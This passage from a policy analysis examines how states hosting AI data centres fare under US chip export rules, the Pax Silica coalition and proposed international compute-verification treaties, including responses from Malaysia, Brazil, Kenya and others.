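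But the rule sets no requirements for the data centres themselves, such as a cybersecurity standard, a right of inspection or a limit on quantity, whereas the Diffusion Rule would have held approved operators to FedRAMP High. Such terms may exist in the 2025 framework or in agreements with the companies, but if so, other governments cannot copy them or judge whether the UAE is keeping them. The strongest safeguard in the text is the ownership condition on G42 and Core42. If they met it, they would answer to American courts, which would give Washington real control. But it is an odd condition for a partnership, because it would require the UAE's leading AI company to stop being Emirati.

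Defenders can argue that political services are evidence of alignment, because a country that takes serious risks alongside the United States is unlikely to pass its technology to an enemy. This argument holds for Iran but is much weaker for China, the main target of the chip controls. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe Gulf ties with China as uncomfortably close, and the UAE did not have to choose between the United States and China to help against Iran.

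The Gulf precedent is discouraging for poorer host states, whichever side is right. Kenya or Paraguay could adopt stricter customs checks and host an American export control officer, but neither could offer a military partnership in the Persian Gulf.

### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

Pax Silica is the State Department's attempt to turn such bilateral deals into a coalition. Helberg launched it in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and chip factories to energy and data centres. As of June 2026, its members included the supplier states Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, and five of the twelve host states compared earlier: the UAE, Qatar, India, Kazakhstan and Argentina (The National, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, 2026). The EU joined that month (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). Bean,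 in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan.

Ten of the members went further on 15 November 2026 and signed the San Francisco Declaration. They were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom. Apart from India, all are high-income countries. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) sets out the contents. The signatories agree on two kinds of asset to protect:

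- sensitive technologies, including goods, software, knowledge and manufacturing capacity, where theft or illicit transfer could give a hostile actor a military, intelligence or economic advantage
- critical infrastructure, including ports, communications, energy networks and the digital platforms that coordinate them

They also propose five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply-chain cooperation, secure industrial hubs, and security and resilience. The text does not name China, but Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026) presents the accord as part of an effort to reduce China's advantage.

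Almost nothing in either document is binding. In the copy of the Pax Silica Declaration published by the Lithuanian government, the signatories "intend" to strengthen cooperation and "seek" to build trusted networks and data centres. Access to technology matters most to a host state, but in the version in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, the signatories promise only to "endeavor" to provide it to trusted partners. The San Francisco Declaration calls for stronger enforcement of protective measures, but these remain each country's own policies. A signatory that let chips be smuggled through its ports would face whatever Washington chose to do under US export law, as it would have before signing.

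Signing changed little for Singapore, which BIS put on the November rule's list of diversion risks four days later. Ordinary membership does not predict access either. Exporters need licences for Kazakhstan, which The National lists as a member, but not for Kenya, which it does not list.

The money is uncertain too. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund for minerals, manufacturing and semiconductor infrastructure. Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much Congress had appropriated or the department had spent (*Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). The department also offered up to $50 million for a system to verify cargo, starting in Panama. The system would combine cryptographic records of shipments with AI risk assessments, and could eventually help catch diverted chips. As of mid-November the outlet had not confirmed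 that anyone had received the award.

Bean acknowledges the complaints that Pax Silica is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, but still considers it the best-placed grouping of its kind. Governments can join such a loose group easily, without ratifying anything, and their working groups may later agree on shared rules for checking buyers. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the signatories an "exclusive" small circle that is politicising the supply chain. The charge is predictable from a state newspaper, but uncommitted governments may well sympathise with it.

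Some opposition comes from inside the coalition. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines, a member, protested over a proposed hub the size of about 3,000 football fields. The Philippine government can commit land to an American initiative, but a later one may cancel the project if voters strongly oppose it.

### The argument for building among democracies

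Phillips-Robins and colleagues begin with what a government gains by hosting a data centre. It can tax the operator, require local partners, enforce rules on data and send inspectors. It also gains bargaining power, because the company has already invested in the site and cannot easily leave. They argue that a country with a meaningful share of the world's AI capacity could gain influence comparable to that of an oil producer in OPEC, and that even a single-digit share would be enough if the government could credibly threaten to take it offline.

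The UAE could soon have the kind of leverage the paper describes, from a single site. The paper projects that AI data centres will draw more than 100,000 MW worldwide by 2030, and the Abu Dhabi campus would account for about 5 percent of that if the partners complete it.

The paper argues that authoritarian states are more dangerous developers of AI than democracies because their officials hide failures and punish people who report them, as Soviet officials did before and after the Chernobyl disaster. Advanced AI could also free such regimes from their need for skilled workers, who may demand rights, and soldiers, who may turn against them. A close race also pushes everyone to cut corners on safety, so a comfortable democratic lead would leave more time for oversight.

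The authors are open to working with the Gulf states, which they accept bring useful resources, but they object to relying on them too heavily. The Gulf produced just over 800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, compared with 4,300 in the United States. At full capacity, the Abu Dhabi campus would use about 44 terawatt-hours a year, more than 5 percent of the region's output. Data centres in the Gulf also cannot satisfy laws that require data to stay in Europe or Asia.

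In their place the paper proposes a loose network of democracies with no formal institution. Canada would contribute hydropower, Australia solar power, northern Europe wind and a cool climate, and several countries would contribute capital. Each government would fast-track projects that bring clean energy or pay for grid upgrades, charge speculative applicants for grid connections, and allow temporary power plants on site. Members would speed up the security screening of each other's investments and agree on common rules for testing AI models and reporting incidents. They could also give each other preferential access to chips. The paper presents the Diffusion Rule as one model for this, but favours negotiating a new version with allies over imposing it.

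The paper leaves unclear whether membership depends on democracy or on alliance with the United States. Brazil is a democracy with abundant hydropower, but the US government has just listed it as a diversion risk. Kenya and Indonesia hold competitive elections. If democracy is enough, all three have a claim to the fast lanes and the chips. Nearly all of the paper's examples are rich allies, though, with India the main exception. If membership requires an alliance, the proposal offers most energy-rich developing countries no more than Pax Silica does.

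Ownership also complicates the argument. The paper concedes that a Microsoft data centre in Kenya is still largely foreign-operated and that Kenya would not automatically control the models there. Supporters of partnership can make the same point about Abu Dhabi, where American companies decide who uses the campus if they run most of it. How far this is true depends on the host government's powers over an operator on its territory, which matter just as much when the host is friendly.

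The plan also poses a difficulty for readers who worry mainly about dangerous AI rather than Chinese AI. The paper's stated aim is to shift construction towards democracies without speeding it up overall. But fast lanes add capacity where they succeed, and the UAE will not cancel its campus if Finland approves one sooner. The paper's common rules for testing and incident reports would reduce the danger, but they are much less developed than its proposals for building.

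### What happens in a war or a change of sides

In March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon Web Services data centres in the UAE and damaged another in Bahrain. The Iranian military also publicly threatened AI infrastructure, including Stargate UAE. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that the fighting disrupted the ports of Jebel Ali and Fujairah, where building materials arrive, and that some developers changed their rules on working in person. They cite an estimate that the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million for $100 million of cover, and insurers had also reduced what they would cover.

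Four months after the strikes, the United States gave the UAE licence-free access to chips, partly as thanks for its help in the same war. An official who considered only the safety of the hardware would probably have restricted exports instead. Supporters of partnership reply that companies can insure and fortify buildings. Even in a prolonged war, the Carnegie paper's own financial model puts the UAE only about 8 percent behind the United States on returns, a gap investors can accept. Military planners would worry instead that an enemy could disable a large share of American computing power in one night.

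Allied territory is not always safer. South Korea, one of the paper's candidate hosts, is within range of North Korean missiles. Spreading clusters across many countries protects against this risk better than choosing only democracies does.

An attack destroys chips, but the owner can keep copies of its models elsewhere, whereas a partner that changes sides would keep the chips and might get the models too. The United States delivered 79 F-14 fighter jets to the Shah's government in Iran in the 1970s and stopped supplying parts after the 1979 revolution, but Iran kept some of them flying for decades. AI chips would lose value sooner, since owners tend to replace them within about three to six years. But a developer can train a model in months, so a cluster cut off from new supplies would remain useful for a long time to whoever had seized it.

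Model weights are harder to protect. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. A 10-gigabit connection can copy that in under 15 minutes, and a later embargo would not recover it. An American company could keep its best models out of the Gulf, but a data centre there cannot run a model without holding its weights in some form. Encrypting the weights and restricting access to the machines makes theft harder but does not rule it out, particularly by a government that controls the building, the power and the police.

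Supporters of partnership answer that a state with tens of billions of dollars in American technology has a strong reason not to steal from its suppliers. That is plausible while relations are good, but the same dependence would give a hostile successor government a reason to seize everything at once, because it would expect Washington to cut off supplies anyway. Democracies change governments too, and the Carnegie paper acknowledges that allied capitals have understandable worries about American reliability. Still, an election in Canada or Finland is much less likely to lead to soldiers entering an American data centre.

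### Whether the allies can build in time

The case for partnership is strongest on speed. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a major project takes about 22 months from approval to the first running chips in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. A project approved in December 2026 would therefore have its first chips running in October 2028 in the UAE and June 2030 in Germany. These are rough estimates from completed and announced projects, and the UAE figure leaves out any delay from the war.

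Europe's own programme is behind even these averages. In June 2025 OpenAI's site in Abilene took delivery of its first Nvidia chips, while the European Commission received 76 non-binding expressions of interest in its plan for AI "Gigafactories". By December Abilene was running at more than 200 MW, but the Commission had still not issued its formal call for proposals. When the Carnegie paper appeared in June 2026, nobody had begun building a Gigafactory.

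The authors reply that governments caused most of these delays and can undo them. Texas connects power projects to its grid in two to three years, compared with five to seven elsewhere in the United States, because it lets generators connect before every transmission upgrade is finished. Britain hopes its AI Growth Zones will shorten waits for a grid connection by up to five years, and France has prepared sites near power stations. Temporary gas turbines or other on-site power can save a year or more, but they cost more and usually pollute more.

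Partnership supporters can point out that Gulf governments already do these things, and that reforms in a democracy have to get past voters. Allied-buildout supporters acknowledge that opposition to data centres is growing in the United States, and see spreading the load among allies as one way to reduce it. Spreading the load may work for Finland and Canada, which have spare land and power. Germany and South Korea would have to halve their waits to match the UAE, and until they do, companies have a strong reason to install new chips elsewhere. France is hedging by pursuing a joint data-centre venture with the UAE, worth over $30 billion and backed by the Emirati investment fund MGX.

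## The treaty view: bring host states into an international verification regime

Suppose a company in Paraguay installs 2,000 H100s near a hydroelectric dam and rents them to an Indian developer who wants to train a very capable model. Neither the November 2026 rule nor more data centres in Canada or Finland would stop this. Supporters of the treaty view want limits on dangerous training that apply in every country, and inspectors who can check that governments enforce them.

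Researchers have published several designs for an international verification regime, but no government has adopted any of them. The designs would require very different things of a country like Paraguay, which imports its chips and has no leading AI developer.

### Why one missing country matters

If most countries ban a dangerous kind of AI training and one does not, developers can rent chips in that one. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, calls such a place a "compute haven", by analogy with a tax haven. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States alone stopped such training, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere,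 they think another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. These are rough guesses, and large data centres in countries outside the agreement would shorten the second period.

A supplier state can refuse to sell chips to a haven, but once the chips have arrived it depends on the host for customs records, policing and access to the data centre. The November rule threatens hosts that tolerate evasion but doesn't reward hosts that uncover it. If a Malaysian official reports a violation, the country may lose its next shipment. A country that enforces strictly on its own can also lose investors to a neighbour with looser checks.

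A treaty could change both calculations. A host would accept declarations and inspections in return for a dependable right to buy chips, and its competitors for data centres would have to accept the same checks. Belfield adds that the supply of chips is easier to control than the supply of nuclear equipment. Each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list of dual-use goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making AI chips have one to three.

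### The draft agreement on superintelligence

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that thinks superintelligence built with current methods would probably cause human extinction. Their paper includes the full text of a draft treaty, led by the United States and China, to halt its development. Governments would keep the halt in place until researchers could show that such systems were safe, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades.

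The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that chips perform. Its main thresholds are:

- more than 10²⁴ FLOP (a one followed by 24 zeros): training a new model is banned
- more than 10²³ FLOP: further training of a model that already exists is banned
- more than 10²² FLOP: training needs advance approval and monitoring
- more than 16 H100-equivalents: the chips must be in a facility declared to the treaty body

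The draft also covers clusters whose chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, so ten H200s would qualify. The processing-power threshold for clusters is about one forty-seventh of the 12 million TPP in the November rule.

The Paraguayan site would be far above it. Scher and colleagues assume that chips work on 8-bit numbers at half their rated speed, which for an H100 is about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second:

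2,000 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second

10²⁴ ÷ (2 × 10¹⁸) = 500,000 seconds, or about 6 days

That assumption is optimistic. DeepSeek needed 2.8 million chip-hours for V3, which Scher and colleagues put at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and at that pace the site would reach the treaty's limit in about 19 days. Either way, a data centre whose chips draw 1.4 MW could break the treaty's central rule in under three weeks, and would pass the monitoring threshold within hours.

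If Paraguay joined the treaty, it would have 120 days to find every covered cluster in the country and bring it into a declared facility. A large data centre could stay where it was and keep its owner, but small clusters might have to move. The government would then send an updated register every 90 days to the Coalition Technical Body, the treaty's administrative arm. It would also have to give that body 14 days' notice and get its approval before moving chips within the country or abroad.

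The Technical Body would coordinate continuous on-site checks, and the United States and China would run their own verification programmes. Before any training run above 10²² FLOP, an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be present and approve it in writing, so either could block it. Paraguayan officials would have no such power over runs in their own country. The country would have to open suspected sites within 24 hours of a demand from the Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China. Paraguay could face up to 20 such inspections a year, but would have a say in choosing the inspectors.

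In return, Paraguay could buy chips from other parties under a presumption of approval and keep running existing AI services. The council's members would fund the regular budget. Countries outside the treaty would face a presumption of denial for AI chips and the machines that make them. They could still rent monitored chips in member countries, although Scher and colleagues suggest members could ban this too.

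The harshest provisions concern banned development. If there is credible evidence that a state "or other actor" is building superintelligence, a party may respond with cyber sabotage, seizure of the chips or a military strike. It should try sanctions and diplomacy first, except in emergencies. Members can be attacked too, and the council reviews an attack only after a party has decided to launch it. A host state could therefore be bombed because of what a foreign tenant was doing in a rented data hall. That risk would give its government a very strong reason to know what its tenants are doing, and another reason to refuse data centres.

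Withdrawing would also be expensive. A state must give 12 months' notice and, in that time, ship all its covered clusters out of the country or make them permanently unusable. Paraguay would lose the data centre but keep the dam.

Scher and colleagues also mention an option they leave out of the draft, in which the great powers could put key AI infrastructure in third countries, where others could confiscate or destroy it if its owner left the treaty. This would give host states a necessary role. Their governments would want to know who would destroy the infrastructure and who could order it.

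### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield starts from the existing export controls. He proposes an International AI Agency that would write safeguards, meaning the declarations, records, monitoring and inspections used to check that a regime's members keep their commitments. The parties to a separate Secure Chips Agreement would enforce these safeguards by not exporting large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. He takes this structure from nuclear energy, where the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) ties nuclear exports to inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

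The safeguards would focus on the largest training runs, which Belfield defines by the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP that regulators were converging on when he wrote. The Paraguayan site would need more than 19 months to reach that even on Scher and colleagues' optimistic assumption, so a small host would have little to police for now. To import chips in bulk, it would need a law requiring developers to report large runs, rules on physical and computer security, and audits of its biggest data centres. The agency would also have a duty to share research, skills and computing, as the IAEA does for nuclear energy. A state that stayed out could not build up a large stock of chips, but the parties could reassess it once it complied.

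Belfield considers the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea enough to found the scheme, because together they could control chip supply. He expects the agency to consist of US allies without China, at least at first.

This makes the agreement much easier to start but a weaker guarantee against havens. Belfield wrote in 2024 that China was years, if not decades, away from having its own supply chain, while Scher and colleagues noted a year later that China already made some notable AI chips. A state that fails its safeguards may one day be able to buy chips from China instead.

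The agreement would also have to bind the suppliers. Belfield names the UAE and Saudi Arabia as large importers that might resent the agreement because they had no effective regulation of frontier AI, meaning the most capable and potentially dangerous models. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, the US would have had to withhold the licence-free access it gave the UAE in July until the agency was satisfied. Other host states would watch to see whether it did.

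### The Pause Button and certification of whole countries

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, call their proposal a "Compute Pause Button". Most of them are independent researchers, and one works with PauseAI, a campaign group. They combine three kinds of control on chips:

- technical limits built into the hardware, such as a cap on the operations a cluster may perform
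- a global registry of chips, with checks on who buys and uses them
- export controls and quotas on how many chips manufacturers may produce

Some treaty proponents mention 10²⁵ FLOP as a possible initial ceiling for training and 10²⁰ operations per second as a possible threshold for clusters. A cluster at that threshold would have about 100,000 H100s, and the chips alone would draw about 70 MW. But 4,000 H100s running at full speed could reach the training ceiling in about a month, so a rule on cluster size alone would miss most of the sites that matter, and enforcement would depend heavily on the caps in the hardware.

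This design is the least legally demanding for a host government but possibly the most intrusive in practice. Paraguay would keep records and check customers, but a chip might also shut down automatically if its owner connected it to too many others, so the host would have to trust whoever set the limit. Production quotas would be a worse problem, because a country that starts building late would compete for a fixed number of chips with companies that have long-standing orders.

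Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose in *International Governance of Civilian AI* that an international organisation certify governments. The organisation would check whether each country's regulator applied common minimum standards, and the regulator would deal with the companies. The model comes from aviation, shipping and anti-money-laundering, where the Financial Action Task Force lists countries with weak controls. Their own summary of the paper, GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, argues that national and regional rules cannot be enough because the harms and the supply chains cross borders.

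This design deals most directly with landlords. Trager and colleagues suggest licensing developers, models trained with more than about 10²⁴ FLOP, data centres with more than about 1,000 chips and the operators of those data centres. An operator would have to account for every chip it bought, protect customers' models from theft, refuse to serve unlicensed developers and report customers who were training frontier models or using them for high-risk purposes. The Paraguayan site would need a licence from Paraguay.

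A small country may not have officials who can monitor companies. Trager and colleagues therefore propose that the organisation do so directly for governments that ask, while those governments keep the power to punish companies. They point to the Kyrgyz Republic, which resolved a serious aviation safety concern after a 2016 audit with help from experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States.

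Certified countries would refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips. The import ban would hurt a host state because its main AI export is computing. For example, a European company whose service ran on uncertified chips in Paraguay could not sell that service in certified markets.

The paper also considers making these trade bans a condition of certification, so that no country has to find the political will to punish a neighbour each time. This has a considerable drawback for small members. If Paraguay joined and Brazil did not, Paraguay would have to block Brazilian products that used AI, which would probably cost Paraguay more than Brazil. The regime could also unravel if a few large markets left.

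### The four designs from a landlord's side

| Design | What the host state would have to do | What it would get | If it stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft superintelligence agreement (Scher and colleagues) | Gather all clusters above 16 H100-equivalents in declared sites, admit inspectors, ban large training runs | Chip purchases with presumed approval, continued use of existing AI | Almost no chips; sanctions, sabotage or strikes if banned development takes place there |
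| Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | Regulate frontier training, accept the agency's monitoring and audits | Bulk imports of advanced chips, help with skills and computing | No large quantities until it complies |
| Compute Pause Button (Al Ramiah and colleagues) | Keep registry records, check customers, accept limits in the hardware | Tracked chips, within production quotas | Export controls |
| Certification of countries (Trager and colleagues) | License data centres above about 1,000 chips and their operators, pass checks on its regulator | Access to chips and to certified markets, monitoring on request | Lost sales in certified markets, probably no advanced chips |

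A host's view of these terms depends on how Washington treats it now. For Malaysia, which already needs licences, a treaty with published criteria could be an improvement. For Kenya and Paraguay, which don't need licences on the basis of location, any of these regimes would add duties, and the superintelligence draft would take away a freedom they have. They would need more than continued access to chips in return.

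### No agreement among the great powers

The draft superintelligence agreement cannot begin without the United States and China, and by its own account the political will does not yet exist. The most recent test of that will came on 19 November 2026, when Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen, the first meeting of the three countries' leaders. *Trump, Putin and Xi hold unprecedented trilateral meeting in China* (The National, 2026) describes AI as one of the forces reshaping global security at the time.

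The meeting appears to have produced no commitment on AI. Xinhua's *Trump calls trilateral summit with Xi, Putin one of most momentous* (2026) reports that the three countries issued a "Heads of State Declaration toward Peace", and that Trump described it as a formal agreement that nuclear conflict must never happen. EconoTimes' *Trump’s Asia Summit Yields Broad Pledges but No Arms-Control Deal* (2026) describes general language on nuclear risks, oil, UN reform and official immunity, without specific steps to carry it out. On the same day, the United States issued its rule restricting Chinese companies' access to rented chips.

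Supporters of a treaty can reply that arms control usually starts with something small. Scher and colleagues sketch a sequence that begins with a joint declaration on responsible AI and early information sharing, and adds inspections and limits only later. The three leaders did not complete the first step at Shenzhen, but they were able to make a joint statement about nuclear war while disagreeing about much else, so a similar statement on AI is conceivable.

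A stronger reply, from Belfield and from Trager and colleagues, is to start before every state has joined. A group of willing states could certify each other, and five supplier states could attach conditions to the chips they supply. Both designs allow for disagreement among the great powers. Trager and colleagues point out that the permanent members of the UN Security Council share an interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons but have divergent interests in regulating AI. A partial regime could reduce carelessness in host states, but it could not stop a race between the United States and China, which Scher and colleagues fear most.

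### A club that freezes today's ranking

According to figures cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), the United States has about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China has about 15 percent. The countries on the initial Executive Council of the superintelligence agreement would therefore hold roughly 90 percent of the capacity it regulates. The council could cap annual chip production, allowing for replacement and "modest expansion", and would have to consent unanimously to transfers of chip-making machines. A country with few chips when the treaty takes effect might have few for decades.

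The training limit has a similar effect. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 existing models that took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Their owners could keep using them, while a Brazilian or Indian laboratory could not train its first such model. It could still adapt an existing model, using up to 10²³ FLOP. On the paper's assumptions, the Paraguayan site would reach that limit in about 14 hours. That much compute is probably enough to improve a model's Guaraní but would not give the country a model of its own.

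The NPT attracts the same complaint, as Belfield acknowledges. He answers that export controls already impose a hierarchy, and that an agreement would at least set out how excluded states could get in. This is a fair argument for Malaysia or China but a weak one for Kenya, which is not excluded now. Scher and colleagues say that the council could admit other states with significant power or leverage over AI. The UAE might qualify if its 5,000 MW campus goes ahead, but small hosts would not. Trager and colleagues come closest to answering the complaint, with a board that represents both leading and other AI states and whose seats could change with countries' capabilities.

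Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, raises a different problem. Writing about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, he argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative deepens global inequality and pushes users out of sight, to smuggled chips, offshore providers or models running on ordinary computers. His remedy includes an international body with a role like the IAEA's, combined with safeguards in the chips that would let models circulate widely. Because he objects to treaties that only forbid things, a regime that also provided monitored cloud computing at subsidised prices would address much of his objection.

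### Rules written for developers

Most of these duties assume that a government has authority over the company doing the training. Belfield's first steps are notices and risk assessments that developers submit to their own governments. A landlord state has no such company. In the Paraguayan example, the developer is Indian, the operator might be American, and neither has to keep its training code in Paraguay. Yet under the superintelligence draft, Paraguay would have to report the run in advance and provide access to all the training code and data.

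Scher and colleagues address cross-border arrangements. Their draft forbids parties to host prohibited research, and they give the example of a company in one country whose employee in a second country operates chips in a third. All three governments would be responsible. This closes a loophole, but it makes the host country responsible for work it may be unable to understand. The Technical Body could also order chips switched off whenever it could not verify their use, and the draft does not specify who would compensate a host country that had borrowed money to build a power station for them.

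Inference, or running finished models, is a further difficulty because many hosts hope to earn their money from it. The draft concentrates on training on the grounds that, as of August 2025, running existing models could not do much to advance superintelligence. It warns that monitoring will become harder as models improve. Models have since become much better at AI research, so a treaty signed now would probably have to cover what tenants do with finished models too. Inspectors would then need to know something about customers' work, which a bank or ministry renting computing in Nairobi is unlikely to welcome.

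The best reply is the certification proposal's scheme for licensing data centres, which gives landlords tasks they can perform: count the chips, identify the customer, refuse the unlicensed and report large runs. Two of the proposal's twelve authors worked at Microsoft, which operates data centres that would need such licences, so presumably a large operator thinks it could accept these duties. However, the proposal covers only civilian AI, so a host's defence ministry, or a foreign military renting a building in the host country, could run a cluster of any size outside it.

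## The host-state view: development, sovereignty and a choice of suppliers

Researchers in rich countries wrote most of the treaty designs, which would give countries such as Paraguay and Malaysia many duties. Host governments see computing as the next stage of industrial development, and they want to decide for themselves whom to host and whose chips to buy.

### The case for hosting

Many of these countries have long exported raw materials and bought back the finished goods. A government with spare electricity can try to break that pattern by selling computing instead of power. An H100 in a full server accounts for about 1.3 kW, or about 1.7 kW with 30 percent added for cooling and losses. If the chip rents for $2 an hour, each kilowatt-hour earns roughly $1.20, which is 24 times what it would earn if sold as electricity at 5 cents.

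The second argument is about political power. *The Compute Hierarchy* (Ereli, 2026), an essay for the Abu Dhabi think tank TRENDS, applies a theory by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. They argue that a state controlling a hub of the world economy can watch what passes through it and cut others off. The November 2026 rule gives Washington both abilities, since American companies must report what they ship to five countries and everyone else in those countries must ask permission. Ereli puts the United States and China at the top of his hierarchy, states such as India and the Gulf monarchies in the middle, and most of Africa, Central Asia and Latin America at the bottom.

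He thinks a country in the lower tiers has no hope of owning every layer of the technology. He recommends picking a few: data centres that run finished models, models for local languages and laws, chip packaging, and hosting, which he expects to give governments bargaining power. Hosting is the doubtful one, because before construction a company can choose between many countries and so can set the terms. The leverage that Phillips-Robins and colleagues see in hosting lasts only from when the chips are installed until they need replacing.

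### How the five listed governments responded

BIS released the text of its rule on 16 November, three days before its formal date, and Singapore responded the same day. Singapore's position was awkward because Megaspeed, a cloud company accused of passing more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms, has its headquarters there. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Ang reports that the government said it did not condone companies using their links with Singapore to get around other countries' laws, and that it was going through the details with US authorities and the affected businesses.

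Thailand was the most accommodating. Its vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said the country was prepared for the rule, did not want to become a transshipment hub for China and would look more closely at data centres. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking industry how it might affect investment. Earlier in the year, it had already done some of the enforcement that Washington wants when its officials raided Megaspeed's local subsidiary at the FBI's request.

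Malaysia has more to lose, having attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). On 18 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to comply. He also asked Washington to explain the licensing requirements and how they apply to services for third parties (The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026)). The treatment of those services is crucial for Malaysian data-centre landlords, whose business is renting to other companies. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that he planned to notify 117 approved projects once Washington officially communicated its requirements. But BIS had already published them, and its rule binds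 companies directly, whether or not their government has been officially notified.

A day later a deputy minister told parliament that customs and other agencies would help review chip shipments for illegal re-export (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). On 1 December Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia would accept a US condition that American companies making chips in Malaysia export them only to the United States. But it would not accept any condition that stopped companies from China or elsewhere investing there and making chips for their own markets. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We will not agree to conditions that go beyond this threshold."

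Anwar was talking about chips leaving Malaysian factories, whereas the November rule covers chips entering Malaysian data centres. His refusal therefore does not conflict with the rule, and he did not promise Chinese tenants access to Nvidia chips. He compared the American condition to a Saudi oil investor requiring that the oil be processed in Saudi Arabia, and he said that American companies such as Google, which has a $15 billion project in Malaysia, are too important to the country's electronics industry to turn away. On this view, investors may attach conditions to their own investments, but no foreign government may decide who else may invest.

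Brazil's government at first said little except that it was assessing the impact of the US restrictions, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*, says the rule could hurt the federal government's plan to buy a supercomputer and its effort to attract private data centres with a tax scheme called Redata. He stresses that the rule is not an embargo.

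Brazilians also wonder why their country is on the list with four Southeast Asian hubs. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) notes that the rule gives no reason and suggests it is a project at the port of Pecém, in the north-eastern state of Ceará. TikTok, whose parent company ByteDance is Chinese, said in 2025 that it would invest more than 200 billion reais (roughly $37 billion) in data-centre capacity there. This probably accounts for most of the $41 billion that Chinese companies announced in Brazil that year. The rule's exemption for recommender systems would cover much of what TikTok does with its chips, but a Brazilian landlord would still need a licence because of the destination. Aragon (2026), in *Brasil na mira da guerra dos chips*, blames Brasília more than Washington, since the country knew its vulnerabilities and built no protection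 against them.

### Kenya, Kazakhstan and the demands at the UN

Kenya has few AI chips, but its national AI strategy, published in March 2025, makes digital infrastructure one of its main pillars. The country's best-known project is a data centre at the Olkaria geothermal field, which Microsoft and G42 announced in May 2024 with a first phase of 100 MW and a possible expansion to 1,000 MW. The full campus would need power equal to more than 40 percent of Kenya's 2025 peak demand of about 2,300 MW. The first phase is much easier to justify because Kenya's geothermal wells run around the clock and the grid cannot use all their output at night.

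Kazakhstan has relied more on the state. It opened a national supercomputer with Nvidia chips in July 2025 and created a ministry for AI two months later. Presight, an Abu Dhabi company in the G42 group, worked on the project. Kazakhstan's supercomputer is running, whereas the Olkaria project has stalled since its announcement. Both governments chose an Emirati partner, so their plans still depend on foreign companies. Computing demand has outgrown Kazakhstan's power supply before. After China banned cryptocurrency mining in 2021, miners moved their machines to Kazakhstan in large numbers. The grid ran short of electricity, and in January 2022 the national operator cut the miners off.

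At the United Nations, developing countries have mostly asked for computing, skills and money to build their AI capacity. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese-drafted resolution on building this capacity, with more than 140 co-sponsors. It also encourages states to keep the business environment for AI open and non-discriminatory, a provision that a country on a US licensing list can cite when objecting to US export controls. The following year the Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027, to give every member state a place to raise such demands.

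The Indian government subsidises some 38,000 GPUs that Indian start-ups and researchers can rent for less than a dollar an hour. India also made access to AI resources one of the themes of the AI Impact Summit it hosted in New Delhi in February 2026. The summit produced a charter on spreading AI more widely, but it is voluntary. At the summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a $3 billion global fund for AI capacity in developing countries. Malaysia alone has attracted over thirty times that amount in data-centre investment, which helps explain why governments that can attract companies put more effort into doing so than into working through the UN.

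### Chinese chips and cloud services

Host governments can also buy from China. Brazil has gone furthest of the five listed states. Machado da Costa (2026) reported on 3 December, in *Governo brasileiro negocia uso de chips chineses de inteligência artificial*, that Serpro, the federal government's data-processing company, had finished testing Huawei equipment and was negotiating its installation in federal systems. Huawei is also due to lead construction of an advanced computing campus in Rio de Janeiro for RNP, the national research network, with 1.28 billion reais (about $230 million) of federal money.

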